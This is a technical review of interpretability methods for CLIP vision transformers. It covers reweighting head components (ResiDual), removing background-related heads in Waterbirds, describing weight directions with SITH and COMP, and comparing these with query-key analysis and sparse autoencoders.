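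OpenCLIP's large model has 64 weights for each of 384 heads and 768 for each of 24 MLPs, or about 43,000 in total. Each weight is the same for all images and all classes. Training can therefore scale or reverse a component, but cannot turn it towards a different concept.

### The missing mean

The published formula subtracts each unit's mean in step 3 and never adds it back. Maiorca restates the formula in his thesis and doesn't add the mean back there either. If the implementation follows the formula, ResiDual changes the model even when every weight equals one, because the sum lacks the average image representation.

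Although the missing vector is the same for every image, leaving it out can change predictions. If M̄ is the sum of the units' means and eₖ is the text vector of class k, leaving out M̄ lowers the score of class k by M̄·eₖ on every image. If M̄·eₖ is the same for all classes, no prediction changes. Otherwise, classes with a larger M̄·eₖ score lower relative to the others than they did before.

For example, suppose the mean in the four-image example is (5, −5) and the classes again have the text vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The head then favors the first class by 12 for image C and by 8 for image D. Removing the mean changes these margins to 2 and −2, which moves D to the second class. If D belongs there, accuracy improves even though no component has changed.

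The learned weights can also shift the class scores. The subtracted mean comes from ImageNet, so the component scores on a new dataset may not average zero. For example, handwritten digits probably all have similar scores on a component that separates grey pictures from colourful ones. The weight on that component adds nearly the same amount to a class's score for every digit, so it does little to distinguish between digits. A large learned weight could therefore correct a preference for some classes instead of amplifying useful information about each image.

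Comparisons with the unmodified model combine the effect of reweighting with the effect of removing the mean. A run with every weight fixed at one would separate the two effects.

### Accuracy with learned weights

Basile and colleagues tested ResiDual on ten image-classification datasets. They compared it with three simpler ways of adapting the model: learning one weight for each head, rescaling the principal components of the final output, and learning a full linear map of the output. The table gives the results for OpenCLIP's large model on three of the datasets, along with the average over all ten.

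| What training adjusts | Number of weights | Average accuracy | Textures (DTD) | Satellite images (EuroSAT) | House numbers (SVHN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Whole heads | 384 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Components of the output | 768 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Components of heads, up to 90% of variance | 13,200 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
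| All components of heads and MLPs | 43,000 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Linear map of the output | 590,000 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

Learning just one weight per head raises average accuracy by 14 points. The gain is largest on images unlike ordinary photographs. Accuracy on handwritten digits rises from 0.54 to 0.97, while accuracy on car models stays at 0.93.

Weighting each component separately adds another seven or eight points. The gain is only three points on satellite images, because weighting the heads had already solved most of the task, but about 15 on textures. Some tasks therefore seem to need different weights for the directions within a head.

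The results do not show that principal components are the best directions to reweight. Any 64 perpendicular directions that span a head's output would also give 64 weights, and having more weights helps in itself. Rotating the directions randomly within each head and retraining would show how much the choice of principal components contributes.

Leaving out the MLPs and the smaller components lowers performance by about one point on average and reduces the number of weights by more than two thirds. This suggests that the leading components of the heads contain most of what is needed for these tasks.

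The other large models gave similar results. ResiDual scored 0.90 to the linear map's 0.89 with OpenAI's CLIP, and 0.88 to 0.86 with BLIP. The linear map was slightly ahead in the two base-size models, 0.86 to 0.85 with OpenAI's CLIP and 0.89 to 0.88 with OpenCLIP. ResiDual's main advantage over a linear map is therefore that it needs far fewer weights.

### House numbers and information lost in the sum

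SVHN is the exception, with ResiDual beating the linear map by 9 to 16 points in all three large models, and by 11 in OpenCLIP. Basile and colleagues suggest that the heads have features relevant to the task that the output lacks. Maiorca describes the useful signal as washing out when all the units combine.

This could happen when two heads cancel each other, as in the earlier stripes example. No map of the output can recover a signal that cancelled in the sum, but setting one head's weight to zero restores it. ResiDual works with about 43,000 scores per image, while the linear map receives only the 768 numbers left after the sum.

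Basile and colleagues support their explanation with the low accuracy of rescaling the output's components on SVHN (0.64, compared with 0.86 for ResiDual). This is weak evidence by itself, because rescaling the output also did much worse than ResiDual on German road signs (0.78 compared with 0.92), yet the linear map reached 0.94. The output therefore contained the information about road signs, but not along its principal components. The linear map's failure on SVHN is better evidence, because the map can combine the output's 768 numbers in any linear way, though a nonlinear classifier might extract more information from the same output.

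### What do trained weights show about the original model?

High accuracy after training shows that the heads' contributions contain enough information for the task, but not that the original model used it. The unmodified model classified 54% of the handwritten digits correctly, so an explanation of its decisions must also account for the 46% it misclassified. The trained model makes different decisions, which need a separate explanation.

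The weights are also hard to interpret one at a time. If two heads contain the same information, training could amplify either one and reach similar accuracy. A component with little variance may need a large weight to have any effect, so a large weight does not necessarily mean a large influence. The variance that a component contributes to the margin after reweighting would be a better measure of its influence.

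The component labels played no part in choosing the weights. To test the labels, a researcher would have to use them to predict which components training will amplify for digits or textures, and then check the prediction. The published results contain only hints of such a match. After Basile and colleagues learned head weights for road signs, the three descriptions that best explained the model's output were an acute triangle, the number 0 and the number thirty. In the unmodified model, the third was "Serene beach sunset". For handwritten digits, however, the top three after reweighting included "Aerial view of a coral reef".

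A comparison using class names but no labelled images gives somewhat better support. Basile and colleagues ranked the heads by how well they fit each task's class names. The top heads for road signs, house numbers and handwritten digits overlapped noticeably, as we would expect if some heads specialise in numerals and signs.

### Removing the background cue in Waterbirds

The Waterbirds experiments are closer to a real test of the labels because researchers chose what to remove by its description. The dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues used in 2019, combines photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Some waterbirds appear on land and some landbirds on water, so a model that relies on the background gets these images wrong. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy across the four combinations of bird and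 background.

Gandelsman and colleagues read TextSpan's descriptions of the late heads and assigned each head a role by hand. They then ablated the direct contributions of all the heads they had labeled as responding to geographical location or the kind of place shown. As a control, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

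| Heads removed | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 | ViT-H-14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 47.7 | 37.2 |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3 | 57.7 | 37.0 |
| Location heads | 57.5 | 72.9 | 43.3 |

In ViT-L-14, intervening on the location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points. The best of five trials with random heads raised it by 10 points, so some of the improvement does not depend on labeling the heads correctly. Choosing the best trial makes this a demanding control, and the gain from the location heads was still 15.2 points larger. In the other two models, it was only 5 to 6 points larger.

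Accuracy on each group shows more directly whether the model relies less on the background. Each cell gives accuracy before and after the removal.

| Model | Waterbirds on water (%) | Waterbirds on land (%) | Landbirds on water (%) | Landbirds on land (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 86.1 → 80.5 | 63.5 → 81.6 | 45.6 → 57.5 | 96.1 → 94.3 |
| ViT-L-14 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 94.8 → 94.9 |
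| ViT-H-14 | 69.8 → 62.3 | 37.2 → 43.3 | 71.0 → 87.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In the intact ViT-L-14, accuracy on landbirds was 47 points lower on water backgrounds than on land. Removing these heads reduced the difference to 22 points, and reduced the corresponding difference for waterbirds from 27 points to 14. The heads therefore contribute background information, consistent with their labels, but about half of the background's effect remains. The remaining effect may come from other heads, the MLPs, or background information that earlier layers had already mixed into the bird's patches.

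Worst-group accuracy alone can be misleading, as it is for ViT-H-14. The model's worst-group accuracy rose by only six points, but the effect of the background shrank from 33 points to 19 for waterbirds and from 25 to 10 for landbirds. Worst-group accuracy stayed low because the model still misclassified too many waterbirds as landbirds.

### Zero or the average?

Gandelsman and colleagues write in the text of their paper that they replaced the heads' contributions with averages, but in the caption for overall accuracy they write that they set them to zero. The two methods differ by a constant vector. With only two classes, this constant moves every image towards the same class, which improves accuracy on one kind of bird and reduces it on the other.

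Gentile and colleagues repeated the removal in ViT-L-14, using zeros as the replacement, and got a worst-group accuracy of 68.0%, compared with the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues had reported. The two groups' intact models differed by only 0.2 points. If the original experiment did use averages, the choice of replacement could account for most of the 4.9-point difference. Yeo and colleagues had found no difference between zeros and averages in their work on bias, so the effect probably depends on the heads and the classes.

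### Removing directions instead of whole heads

Removing a whole head also removes anything else it contributes. Gentile and colleagues therefore removed individual directions, which they had extracted from the heads' value-output matrices and described with words. The last four layers of ViT-L-14 have 4,096 such directions, too many to inspect by hand. They gave GPT-5-mini, a language model, five concepts for each direction and had it rate from 1 to 5 how closely these related to backgrounds or locations. They then zeroed the singular value of every direction rated 3 or higher.

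| What was removed | Overall accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.5 | 47.9 |
| Random directions, average of five runs | 72.0 | 45.1 |
| Location heads, set to zero | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Directions rated as background or location | 82.7 | 70.6 |

Removing the same number of random directions slightly lowered accuracy, so the 22.7-point gain must depend on which directions the language model selected. This is good evidence that the descriptions carry information about the directions.

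The evidence that directions work better than whole heads is weaker. The advantage is 2.6 points, and the two selections differed in method as well as level of detail. People chose the heads using ChatGPT's image descriptions, while a language model chose the directions using the much larger vocabulary of ConceptNet, a database of concepts. The result for directions is also lower than the 72.9% that Gandelsman and colleagues reported for whole heads. A fairer comparison would use the same vocabulary and judge for both.

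Gandelsman and colleagues changed only the heads' direct contributions to the output. Setting a singular value to zero instead changes the weights, so it also affects the patch tokens and the computations in later layers.

Using a language model as the judge makes the selection easier to repeat, but the threshold of 3 is still a human choice. In both experiments, people also had to decide that the background was the misleading cue. The descriptions helped them find where the model represents the background, but could not have shown that relying on it was a mistake, because the background is useful evidence for tasks such as recognising scenes.

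Neither experiment removed principal components of the heads' outputs, but the same procedure would work for them. A judge would rate the components' labels, and the experimenter would set the selected components' weights to zero and keep the means.

### Side effects

Removing the location heads lowered accuracy on waterbirds in front of water by only one point in ViT-L-14, compared with 5.6 points in ViT-B-16 and 7.5 in ViT-H-14. Some loss is expected because the background had helped the model classify these images, so the drop alone cannot show whether the edit also damaged the representation of the bird.

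Other tasks could separate the two explanations. If the labels are right, removing the location heads should lower accuracy on scenes and landmarks but leave accuracy on textures or on birds against a plain background almost unchanged. Waterbirds accuracy mainly tests whether the intended behaviour changes, not whether other behaviour stays the same.

Gentile and colleagues also looked for directions related to violence, nudity and other unsafe content, again using a language model as the judge. They set the strongly related directions to zero and reversed the moderately related ones, which changes a direction's contribution by twice as much as removing it. They wanted the model to find the safe counterpart of an image or caption even when the query was unsafe.

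The edit changed results for safe queries by less than one percentage point, but it also had little of the intended effect on unsafe ones. For unsafe captions, the share of searches with the right safe image among the first ten results rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. For unsafe images, the corresponding share rose from 38.9% to 40.4%. Safe-CLIP, a model trained from OpenAI's CLIP for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%, though it did worse on safe queries. The selected directions may have been mislabeled, or the model may represent unsafe content in many other places.

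### Amplifying what a task needs

Descriptions can also guide which directions to amplify. Gentile and colleagues compared the concepts for each direction with concepts related to a task's class names, and scaled the direction's singular value up or down accordingly. They used no labelled images and never scaled a direction below 0.8 times its original strength.

| Dataset | Intact (%) | Random scaling (%) | Scaling by description (%) |
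|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Textures | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

The gains are consistent but at most one point. On the same texture dataset, ResiDual gained 21 points, even though it started from a higher accuracy. The comparison is rough because the two methods scale different directions and ResiDual has no lower limit on its weights. Still, it suggests that most of ResiDual's improvement comes from the labelled images, since choosing weights by description has so far achieved much less.

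## How do components of the outputs differ from components of the weights?

Gentile and colleagues removed and rescaled directions found by an SVD of each head's value-output matrix, which requires no images. These are the directions the head amplifies most strongly. The principal components of a head's contributions also depend on what the head receives from a particular set of images.

### How the inputs link the two

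For each image, a head averages its normalised input tokens according to the attention weights, then multiplies this average, the pooled input, by its value-output matrix. Here W combines that matrix with the final projection, and the scale of the final normalisation is treated as constant. The pooled inputs are stored as rows, like the contributions, so W multiplies them from the right and is the transpose of the earlier W.

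Stack the pooled inputs of K images in a matrix A and subtract the mean from every row. The head's biases add the same vector for every image, so centring removes them, and the centred contribution matrix is X = A W. Then XᵀX = Wᵀ(AᵀA)W, and dividing by K gives

covariance of the contributions = Wᵀ Σ W

where Σ is the covariance of the pooled inputs. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity, and the covariance of the contributions is the same multiple of WᵀW. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of W, so the two methods find the same directions in the same order.

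To see what happens otherwise, factor the matrix itself as W = U S Vᵀ. The columns of U are now the head's reading directions, the columns of V are its writing directions, and sⱼ is the strength of the connection between uⱼ and vⱼ. For a pooled input x, the output along vⱼ is sⱼ(x·uⱼ), so

variance of the output along vⱼ = sⱼ² × variance of the input along uⱼ

If the inputs along different reading directions are uncorrelated, the writing directions are still principal components of the outputs, but their ranking can change unless the inputs have equal variance along those reading directions. If the inputs are correlated, the principal components can also point in different directions.

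Suppose W stretches the first axis by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, and the inputs have variances of 1 and 9 along these axes. The first axis ranks higher in a decomposition of the weights, but the second ranks higher in a decomposition of the outputs, because the output variance is 2² × 1 = 4 along the first axis and 1² × 9 = 9 along the second.

If the two inputs also have a covariance of 2, the covariance matrix of the outputs becomes

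[4 4; 4 9]

and its first component lies 29 degrees from the second axis. The writing directions are still the two axes, since W has not changed.

Yu and Wu counted the directions needed to retain 90% of the energy in the inputs, weights and outputs of two linear layers in each block of DeiT-B, a vision transformer. The outputs needed the fewest. These layers are not value-output matrices, but the same relation holds for any linear layer, and it shows how the inputs can contribute to this result. If the stretches are 2 and 1 and the input variances are 9 and 1, the output variances are 36 and 1. The first axis then has 80% of the squared stretch and 90% of the input variance, but 97% of the output variance.

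### SITH

Gentile and colleagues call their method SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). SITH first accounts for layer normalisation, which changes the tokens before they reach the head, by multiplying the learned scale into the value weights. It leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which changes a token's length but not its direction.

Subtracting the mean changes the direction, because it removes the part of a token that is the same in every coordinate. Gentile and colleagues remove this part from the weights by subtracting the mean of each column of the value matrix and of each row of the output matrix. This loses nothing useful on the output side, because every later layer and the final projection start by normalising their input.

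SITH then applies SVD to the product of the two matrices and maps each writing direction into the space shared with text, using the final normalisation and projection. Because the SVD comes before the projection, the projected directions are generally neither perpendicular nor ranked by size in the output space. They can therefore differ from the principal components of the head's contributions even if the inputs vary equally in all directions.

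To reduce the gap between image and text vectors, the method also subtracts an average image vector from each projected direction and an average text vector from each concept. The image average comes from CC12M, a collection of 12 million captioned images, so the naming step uses some data even though the SVD does not. After the subtraction, the vectors used to name v and −v are no longer exact opposites.

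### Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit

SITH describes a direction as a weighted sum of a few concepts, with no negative weights. Choosing the concepts with the highest cosine similarity to the direction would often miss part of its meaning. For a direction that represents a red apple, this method might choose several words for apples and nothing about red. Non-negative orthogonal matching pursuit avoids this problem, but it can return an incoherent list of concepts.

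Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP) balances the two aims. At each step it adds the concept γ with the highest value of

r·γ + λ × (average similarity of γ to the concepts already chosen)

where r is the unexplained remainder of the direction. With λ = 0, it is ordinary non-negative matching pursuit. Gentile and colleagues mostly used λ = 0.3 and five concepts.

COMP's preference for coherent descriptions can make it leave out the concept that best fits the remainder. In an invented example, the first concept is "snow", and the remainder has an inner product of 0.30 with "letters" and 0.22 with "ice". If "ice" has a similarity of 0.5 to "snow" and "letters" has none, COMP scores "ice" 0.37 and "letters" 0.30, so it chooses "ice" even though "letters" fits the remainder better. A coherent list from COMP is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents only one thing.

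The table shows some of the concepts that COMP chose for five writing directions in ViT-L-14.

| Direction | Concepts |
|---|---|
| Layer 23, head 8, first | Pink red; red telephone; scarlet reds |
| Layer 22, head 7, first | Late December; winterwear; barren trees in winter |
| Layer 21, head 11, fourth | Ocean beach; surf culture; Southern California |
| Layer 20, head 4, first | Two girls; two combatants; comedy duos |
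| Layer 23, head 0, fourth | Comforting drink; steel wines; stainless iron |

The first four have an obvious theme. The last seems to mix steel with drinks, even though COMP favours coherent lists.

Reading directions can have names too. In head 8 of layer 23, the first five reading and writing directions all concern colours, but the colours in a pair differ. One pair reads yellow and writes blue, and another reads orange and writes purple. Taken literally, the first of these pairs would mean that yellow in the input adds blue to the output. The pairs are better evidence that the head deals with colour than of how it uses colour.

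### How well do the descriptions fit?

Gentile and colleagues measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from 5, 10, 20 or 50 concepts. They also asked GPT-5-mini to rate the coherence of each list of concepts from 1 to 5. Choosing the concepts most similar to the direction gave coherent lists, but fidelity was poor and barely improved even with 50 concepts. Matching pursuit had high fidelity but gave less coherent lists, even with only five concepts. COMP's fidelity was nearly as high as matching pursuit's, and its lists were more coherent.

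Some of COMP's advantage in coherence is built in, because it selects concepts partly for their similarity to each other. In the plots for layers 20 to 22, no method's fidelity gets much above 0.7, and a cosine similarity of 0.7 leaves about half of a direction's squared length unexplained. Gentile and colleagues suggest that the rest may be noise or other content that has no name.

Part of the shortfall comes from the final projection, which erases at least a quarter of the residual stream's directions. A reconstruction made from text vectors cannot restore them, so a direction with no special relation to the projection could reach a fidelity of at most about 0.87.

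Fidelity and coherence improved towards the last layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest this may be because the dictionary consists mostly of abstract concepts, which suit late layers better, and because the final projection is less appropriate for vectors from earlier in the network. The second reason would also explain why reading directions had slightly lower fidelity than writing directions.

The ConceptNet dictionary has 1.35 million concepts, compared with TextSpan's 3,498 descriptions. It gave the highest fidelity of four dictionaries with every method and number of concepts. Its size alone would produce some of this improvement. Among 1.35 million random vectors in 768 dimensions, the best match for any given direction has a cosine similarity of about 0.17, compared with 0.13 among 3,498. Describing random directions with the same dictionary would show how much fidelity to expect by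 chance.

To test whether the unexplained part matters for predictions, Gentile and colleagues replaced the writing directions in the last layer with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and on datasets of cars, flowers and pets. Accuracy barely fell. This is better evidence than fidelity alone that the concepts capture what the model uses, but the test changed only one of 24 layers, and the other late layers could make up for some of the errors. The most informative comparison is therefore with a model in which all the heads of the last layer are set to zero, which the researchers also plotted.

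### Matching directions with images

A description made only from text might not match what the direction represents in images. Gentile and colleagues therefore searched CC12M for the images whose class token at the head's layer had the highest cosine similarity with a direction. A language model that accepts images then rated from 0 to 2 how well the concepts matched four of these images. The descriptions scored consistently high in the last four layers, especially the last one. TextSpan's descriptions scored lower, even with ConceptNet as the dictionary.

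The rating was fairly lenient. Symbolic and indirect connections counted, and two matching images out of four were enough for the top score. Gentile and colleagues also prompted the model to "be imaginative". The comparison with TextSpan is more informative than the scores, since both methods had the same judge. But the images were retrieved for a single direction, which gave SITH an advantage because its descriptions each cover one direction, while TextSpan's cover a whole head.

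The search also used the complete state of the class token, which includes contributions from every earlier layer. If the best matches for a direction show winter landscapes, the direction probably represents winter in the residual stream, but the head itself may not have added that information. Ranking the images by the head's own contribution along the direction would test whether it did.

### What stays the same after fine-tuning?

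If the writing directions are a stable part of the model, a little further training should not replace them. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the last four layers on flowers, pets and birds, for 10 epochs each, once by changing all the weights in these matrices and once with LoRA, which trains only a low-rank update. They compared the directions before and after using the spectral similarity measure of Basile and colleagues, but took the absolute value of each inner product.

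The directions changed very little, which is partly to be expected after short training. The measure also gives most of its weight to the strongest directions. The small changes were still related to the task. An SVD of the difference between the new and old value-output matrices gave directions with descriptions such as "alpine flowers" after training on flowers and "english bulldog" after training on pets. A language model judged most of these directions relevant to the training data.

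Gentile and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly reweights existing directions. A stricter test is to hold the directions fixed and see whether the model can still adapt. *Singular Value Few-shot Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Koleilat, Rivaz and Xiao, 2025) does something close to this with a method called CLIP-SVD. The method factors the attention and MLP weight matrices in both of CLIP's encoders, freezes the singular vectors, and trains only the singular values, which make up 0.04% of the model's parameters.

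CLIP-SVD outperformed earlier adaptation methods on 11 natural-image and 10 medical-image datasets, using 1 to 16 labelled images per class. Rescaling singular values is therefore enough for much of the adaptation. But CLIP-SVD factors the value and output matrices separately. Changing the singular values of either one can rotate the singular vectors of their product, so the directions in which a head writes may still change.

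Koleilat and colleagues also used TextSpan to describe the heads whose singular values changed most. The head that changed most for satellite images was one for aerial landscapes, and for textures it was one for the texture of everyday objects. For scenes, the head that changed second most concerned numbers and symbols, which is harder to explain. Unlike ResiDual, which rescales components of the outputs, CLIP-SVD also changes what later layers compute.

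### What a head could write and what it does write

The main argument for analysing weights is that the result doesn't depend on which images are used. For example, someone who analysed the shades-of-grey head's outputs only on colourless sketches could miss its response to colour, but the head's value-output matrix is the same for all images.

An SVD of the weights also has an advantage for rare content, which adds little to the variance of a head's output. It does not depend on how often a class appears in a test set, although the class's frequency in the training data may have influenced the weights. It also has no sampling error, because it does not use a sample of images.

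But a large singular value shows only that the head would respond strongly to a suitable input. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a direction's contribution also depends on the attention scores and on "how well input tokens align with the corresponding reading direction".

A researcher therefore needs the outputs to explain a model's predictions on particular images. The weights are better for finding out what a head might do on untested images, or for editing the model permanently. The Waterbirds experiment shows that edits chosen from weights can have large effects, but measuring those effects required images.

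The two approaches agree on the general role of some heads. The winter direction in the table belongs to head 7 of layer 22, which Basile and colleagues identified from its outputs as a head for seasons. The California direction belongs to head 11 of layer 21, which Gandelsman and colleagues labelled as a head for geographical location. Gentile and colleagues report many such matches with TextSpan.

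Agreement at this level is weaker evidence than it seems, because every output of a head is a constant plus a combination of the head's writing directions. If all of those directions concern places, the outputs will vary with places whatever the inputs are. The two methods are more likely to disagree about the order of the directions within a head, or about which mixture of them forms a component. Comparing SITH's directions with the principal components of the same heads would test this.

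*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) describes the whole space spanned by a language-model head's weight directions, rather than choosing between them. It finds representative words by projecting the model's vocabulary vectors onto this space. The inputs can change which directions dominate the head's outputs, but the outputs always stay within the space, apart from a constant offset.

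A researcher can also keep SITH's directions and descriptions but rank them by how much the head uses them on a particular set of images. The researcher records the pooled input x for each image and calculates the variance of sⱼ(x·uⱼ) across the set. The descriptions stay the same for every dataset. Unlike scores on principal components, the values for different directions can be correlated, so the variance along one direction may partly duplicate the variance along another.

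### Where a head looks

The pooled input depends on the attention weights, which come from a different pair of matrices. Multiplying a head's query and key weights gives an interaction matrix, and SVD splits it into pairs of directions uₙ and vₙ with singular values σₙ. The attention score of token i for token j, before the softmax, is then proportional to

Σₙ σₙ (zᵢ·uₙ)(zⱼ·vₙ)

The attention score rises when the first token matches uₙ and the second matches vₙ. These directions help explain which tokens a head attends to, but they don't explain what it outputs.

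Pan, Philip and colleagues (2024) introduced this analysis for vision transformers in *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers*. They found pairs that connect parts of the same object, related objects, or an object and its background. They also measured attention in 16 models on 2,001 pictures in which one object differs from the rest. In most models, tokens in early layers attended mainly to the same kind of object, and in deeper layers attention shifted towards the background and other objects. SimMIM, which learns by predicting hidden pixels, instead showed more attention to the same objects in later layers, but this trend disappeared after fine-tuning for classification.

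A pair of directions can also represent position instead of content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) separates the two by splitting each patch token into an overall mean, the average for its position, and a remainder that depends on the image. It calculates how much each part contributes to each pair of directions. On 5,000 ImageNet images, content-content interactions dominated in both DINOv2 and a transformer trained with labels, followed by content-position interactions. DINOv2 relied more on content-position interactions and used more pairs of directions. The study takes the directions from the weights and measures their use on images, much like the suggested ranking of SITH's directions.

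Both studies are about attention from patch tokens. Their findings may not apply to a head's contribution to the image representation, which depends on where the class token attends.

Like output directions, query-key directions can differ from the features a model uses, and for a similar reason. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) analyses a simplified head trained to attend whenever one feature is present in the first token and another in the second. It proves that the head's interaction matrix has a single pair of singular vectors, proportional to Σ₁⁻¹x and Σ₂⁻¹y, where x and y are the two feature directions, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how all the features in each token are spread across the space.

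If the features are spread equally in all directions, the singular vectors match x and y exactly. Otherwise they tilt away from directions that many other features share, because those directions would cause false matches. For example, if the spreads along two axes are 1 and 9, a feature pointing along (1, 1) would have the singular vector (1, 0.11), which is 39 degrees away.

In simulations by Franco and colleagues, training pushed the features that mattered to the head towards right angles with the others, which aligned the singular vectors with them. The researchers could not observe features directly in the language models GPT-2 and Pythia, so they tested whether a few pairs of singular vectors account for most of an attention score, as they should if singular vectors match features. The results were consistent with this.

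## Are orthogonal components the right units of explanation?

SVD always returns orthogonal directions, and never more of them than the space has dimensions. A model's concepts may not fit either restriction. The directions for "snow" and "ice" probably overlap, and a head with 64 dimensions may respond to hundreds of concepts. Wang and colleagues note that superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap, is still a debated hypothesis. If it holds inside attention heads, many principal components will mix several concepts.

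### Two overlapping concepts

Suppose a head adds a·(1, 0) for one concept and b·(0.6, 0.8) for another. The strengths a and b vary independently from image to image, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The two directions are 53 degrees apart, and the covariance matrix of the contributions is

[1.36 0.48; 0.48 0.64]

Its eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4. The first component lies along the sum of the two directions, (1.6, 0.8), and the second along their difference, (0.4, −0.8). An image's scores on the two components are 0.89(a + b) and 0.45(a − b), so each component mixes the two concepts.

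An image with only the first concept and an image with only the second, at equal strength, get the same score on the first component. The top-scoring images would therefore show a mixture of the two concepts, and a researcher might give the component a vague name that covers both. Removing the component to get rid of one concept would remove 80% of the squared length of each concept's vector.

Unequal variances help recover only one of the concepts. If a has variance 9 and b has variance 1, the first component is 3 degrees from the first concept. The second component has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is 40 degrees from the second concept.

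Collecting more images doesn't solve the problem. A head with two perpendicular concepts, with variances of 1.6 and 0.4, could have the same covariance matrix as a head whose concepts aren't perpendicular, and the components depend only on that matrix. Telling the two cases apart requires some other property of the data, and sparsity is one candidate. If each concept is absent from most images, most of the nonzero contributions fall on one of two lines, which are the concept directions.

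### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to copy its input while using only a few of its internal units at a time. For an input vector x it computes

z = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d z + b_d

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the learned directions, called features, and z contains their strengths. There are usually several times as many features as dimensions, and they can point in any direction. Training adjusts the weights and biases to minimise the average of

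‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the copying error, and the second penalises large activations. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

The two-concept example shows why the penalty can favour concepts over principal components. An image with only the second concept, at strength 2, has the contribution (1.2, 1.6). With the concept directions as features, a single activation of 2 reproduces this contribution exactly, and the penalty is 2λ. With the principal components as features (and their negatives, since activations cannot be negative), reproducing it takes two activations, 1.79 and 0.89, and the penalty is 2.68λ.

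For an image with both concepts at strength 1, the contribution lies exactly along the first component, so the penalty is lower with the components (1.79λ) than with the concepts (2λ). The method therefore relies on concepts rarely appearing together. A large dictionary can also learn a third feature for the combination, which a researcher might mistake for a separate concept.

SVD and SAEs are more closely related than they look. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe both as dictionary learning, which approximates a data matrix A by a product UVᵀ of coefficients U and directions V. The methods differ in what they require:

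- PCA requires perpendicular directions.
- K-means clustering allows each input only one direction.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or V.
- An SAE limits how many coefficients are active and computes them with a network.

### Sparse autoencoders on attention outputs

The most detailed study of attention outputs, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024), concerns language models. The researchers joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer and trained one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the result. In GPT-2 Small, the SAEs for the 12 layers averaged between 3 and 21 active features and recovered 76% to 99% of the loss increase caused by setting their layer's output to zero. They examined 30 features per layer and judged about 80% of them interpretable.

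They then asked which features belong to which head. Each feature direction consists of one slice per head, so they measured a head's share of a feature by the length of its slice. They inspected the ten features with the largest share for each of the 144 heads and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. This supports looking for units smaller than a head, but it does not show whether those units are perpendicular.

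Kissane and colleagues trained on whole layers because one feature may be spread over several heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* instead gives each CLIP head its own encoder and uses a joint decoder to predict the layer's output. Its main evidence for separate encoders is a comparison with a single dictionary of the same capacity.

The resulting features helped the researchers locate the heads that respond to text. For each feature, they measured how similar the images that activated it most strongly were in CLIP's embedding space. The images for object features were similar, while those for text features had little in common except similar printed words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor". Shifting the attention of the text heads away from the image patches improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy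 on ordinary pictures by less than 1%. This is good evidence that the dictionary identified the right heads, but weaker evidence about individual features, because the intervention changed whole heads.

*Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) questions whether heads are natural units. In a vision transformer with 12 heads per layer, activity and contributions were hardly more unevenly distributed over the heads than over random groups of hidden dimensions, and the paper concludes that heads are minimally specialised. But a head can respond to a single property and still contribute about as much as other heads on most images, so this result does not contradict the letters head or the colour head.

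### Sparse autoencoders on whole vision models

Most SAEs for vision transformers are trained on the residual stream. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains TopK SAEs on every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a transformer trained with labels, which explain more than 85% of the variance. The researchers annotated 6,600 features by hand, including detectors for curves and for positions in the image. In blind ratings, both the researchers and 16 non-experts found the features more interpretable than single neurons.

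The same study built simplified versions of each model from its most important features or neurons, and measured how much of the target class's score they preserved. Averaged over different sizes, the features preserved 82% in CLIP and 94% in the model trained with labels, compared with 32% and 61% for neurons. However, neurons are a weak baseline here. Comparing the features with principal components would have shown whether overlapping directions are better than perpendicular ones.

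SAEs are also not always sparse. *Prisma* (2025), an open-source toolkit, includes SAEs for the patch tokens of CLIP's ViT-B-32 that explain 99% of the variance. In nine of the first ten layers, they average more than 850 active features per token. The tokens have only 768 dimensions, so the full set of principal components would reconstruct them exactly with fewer numbers.

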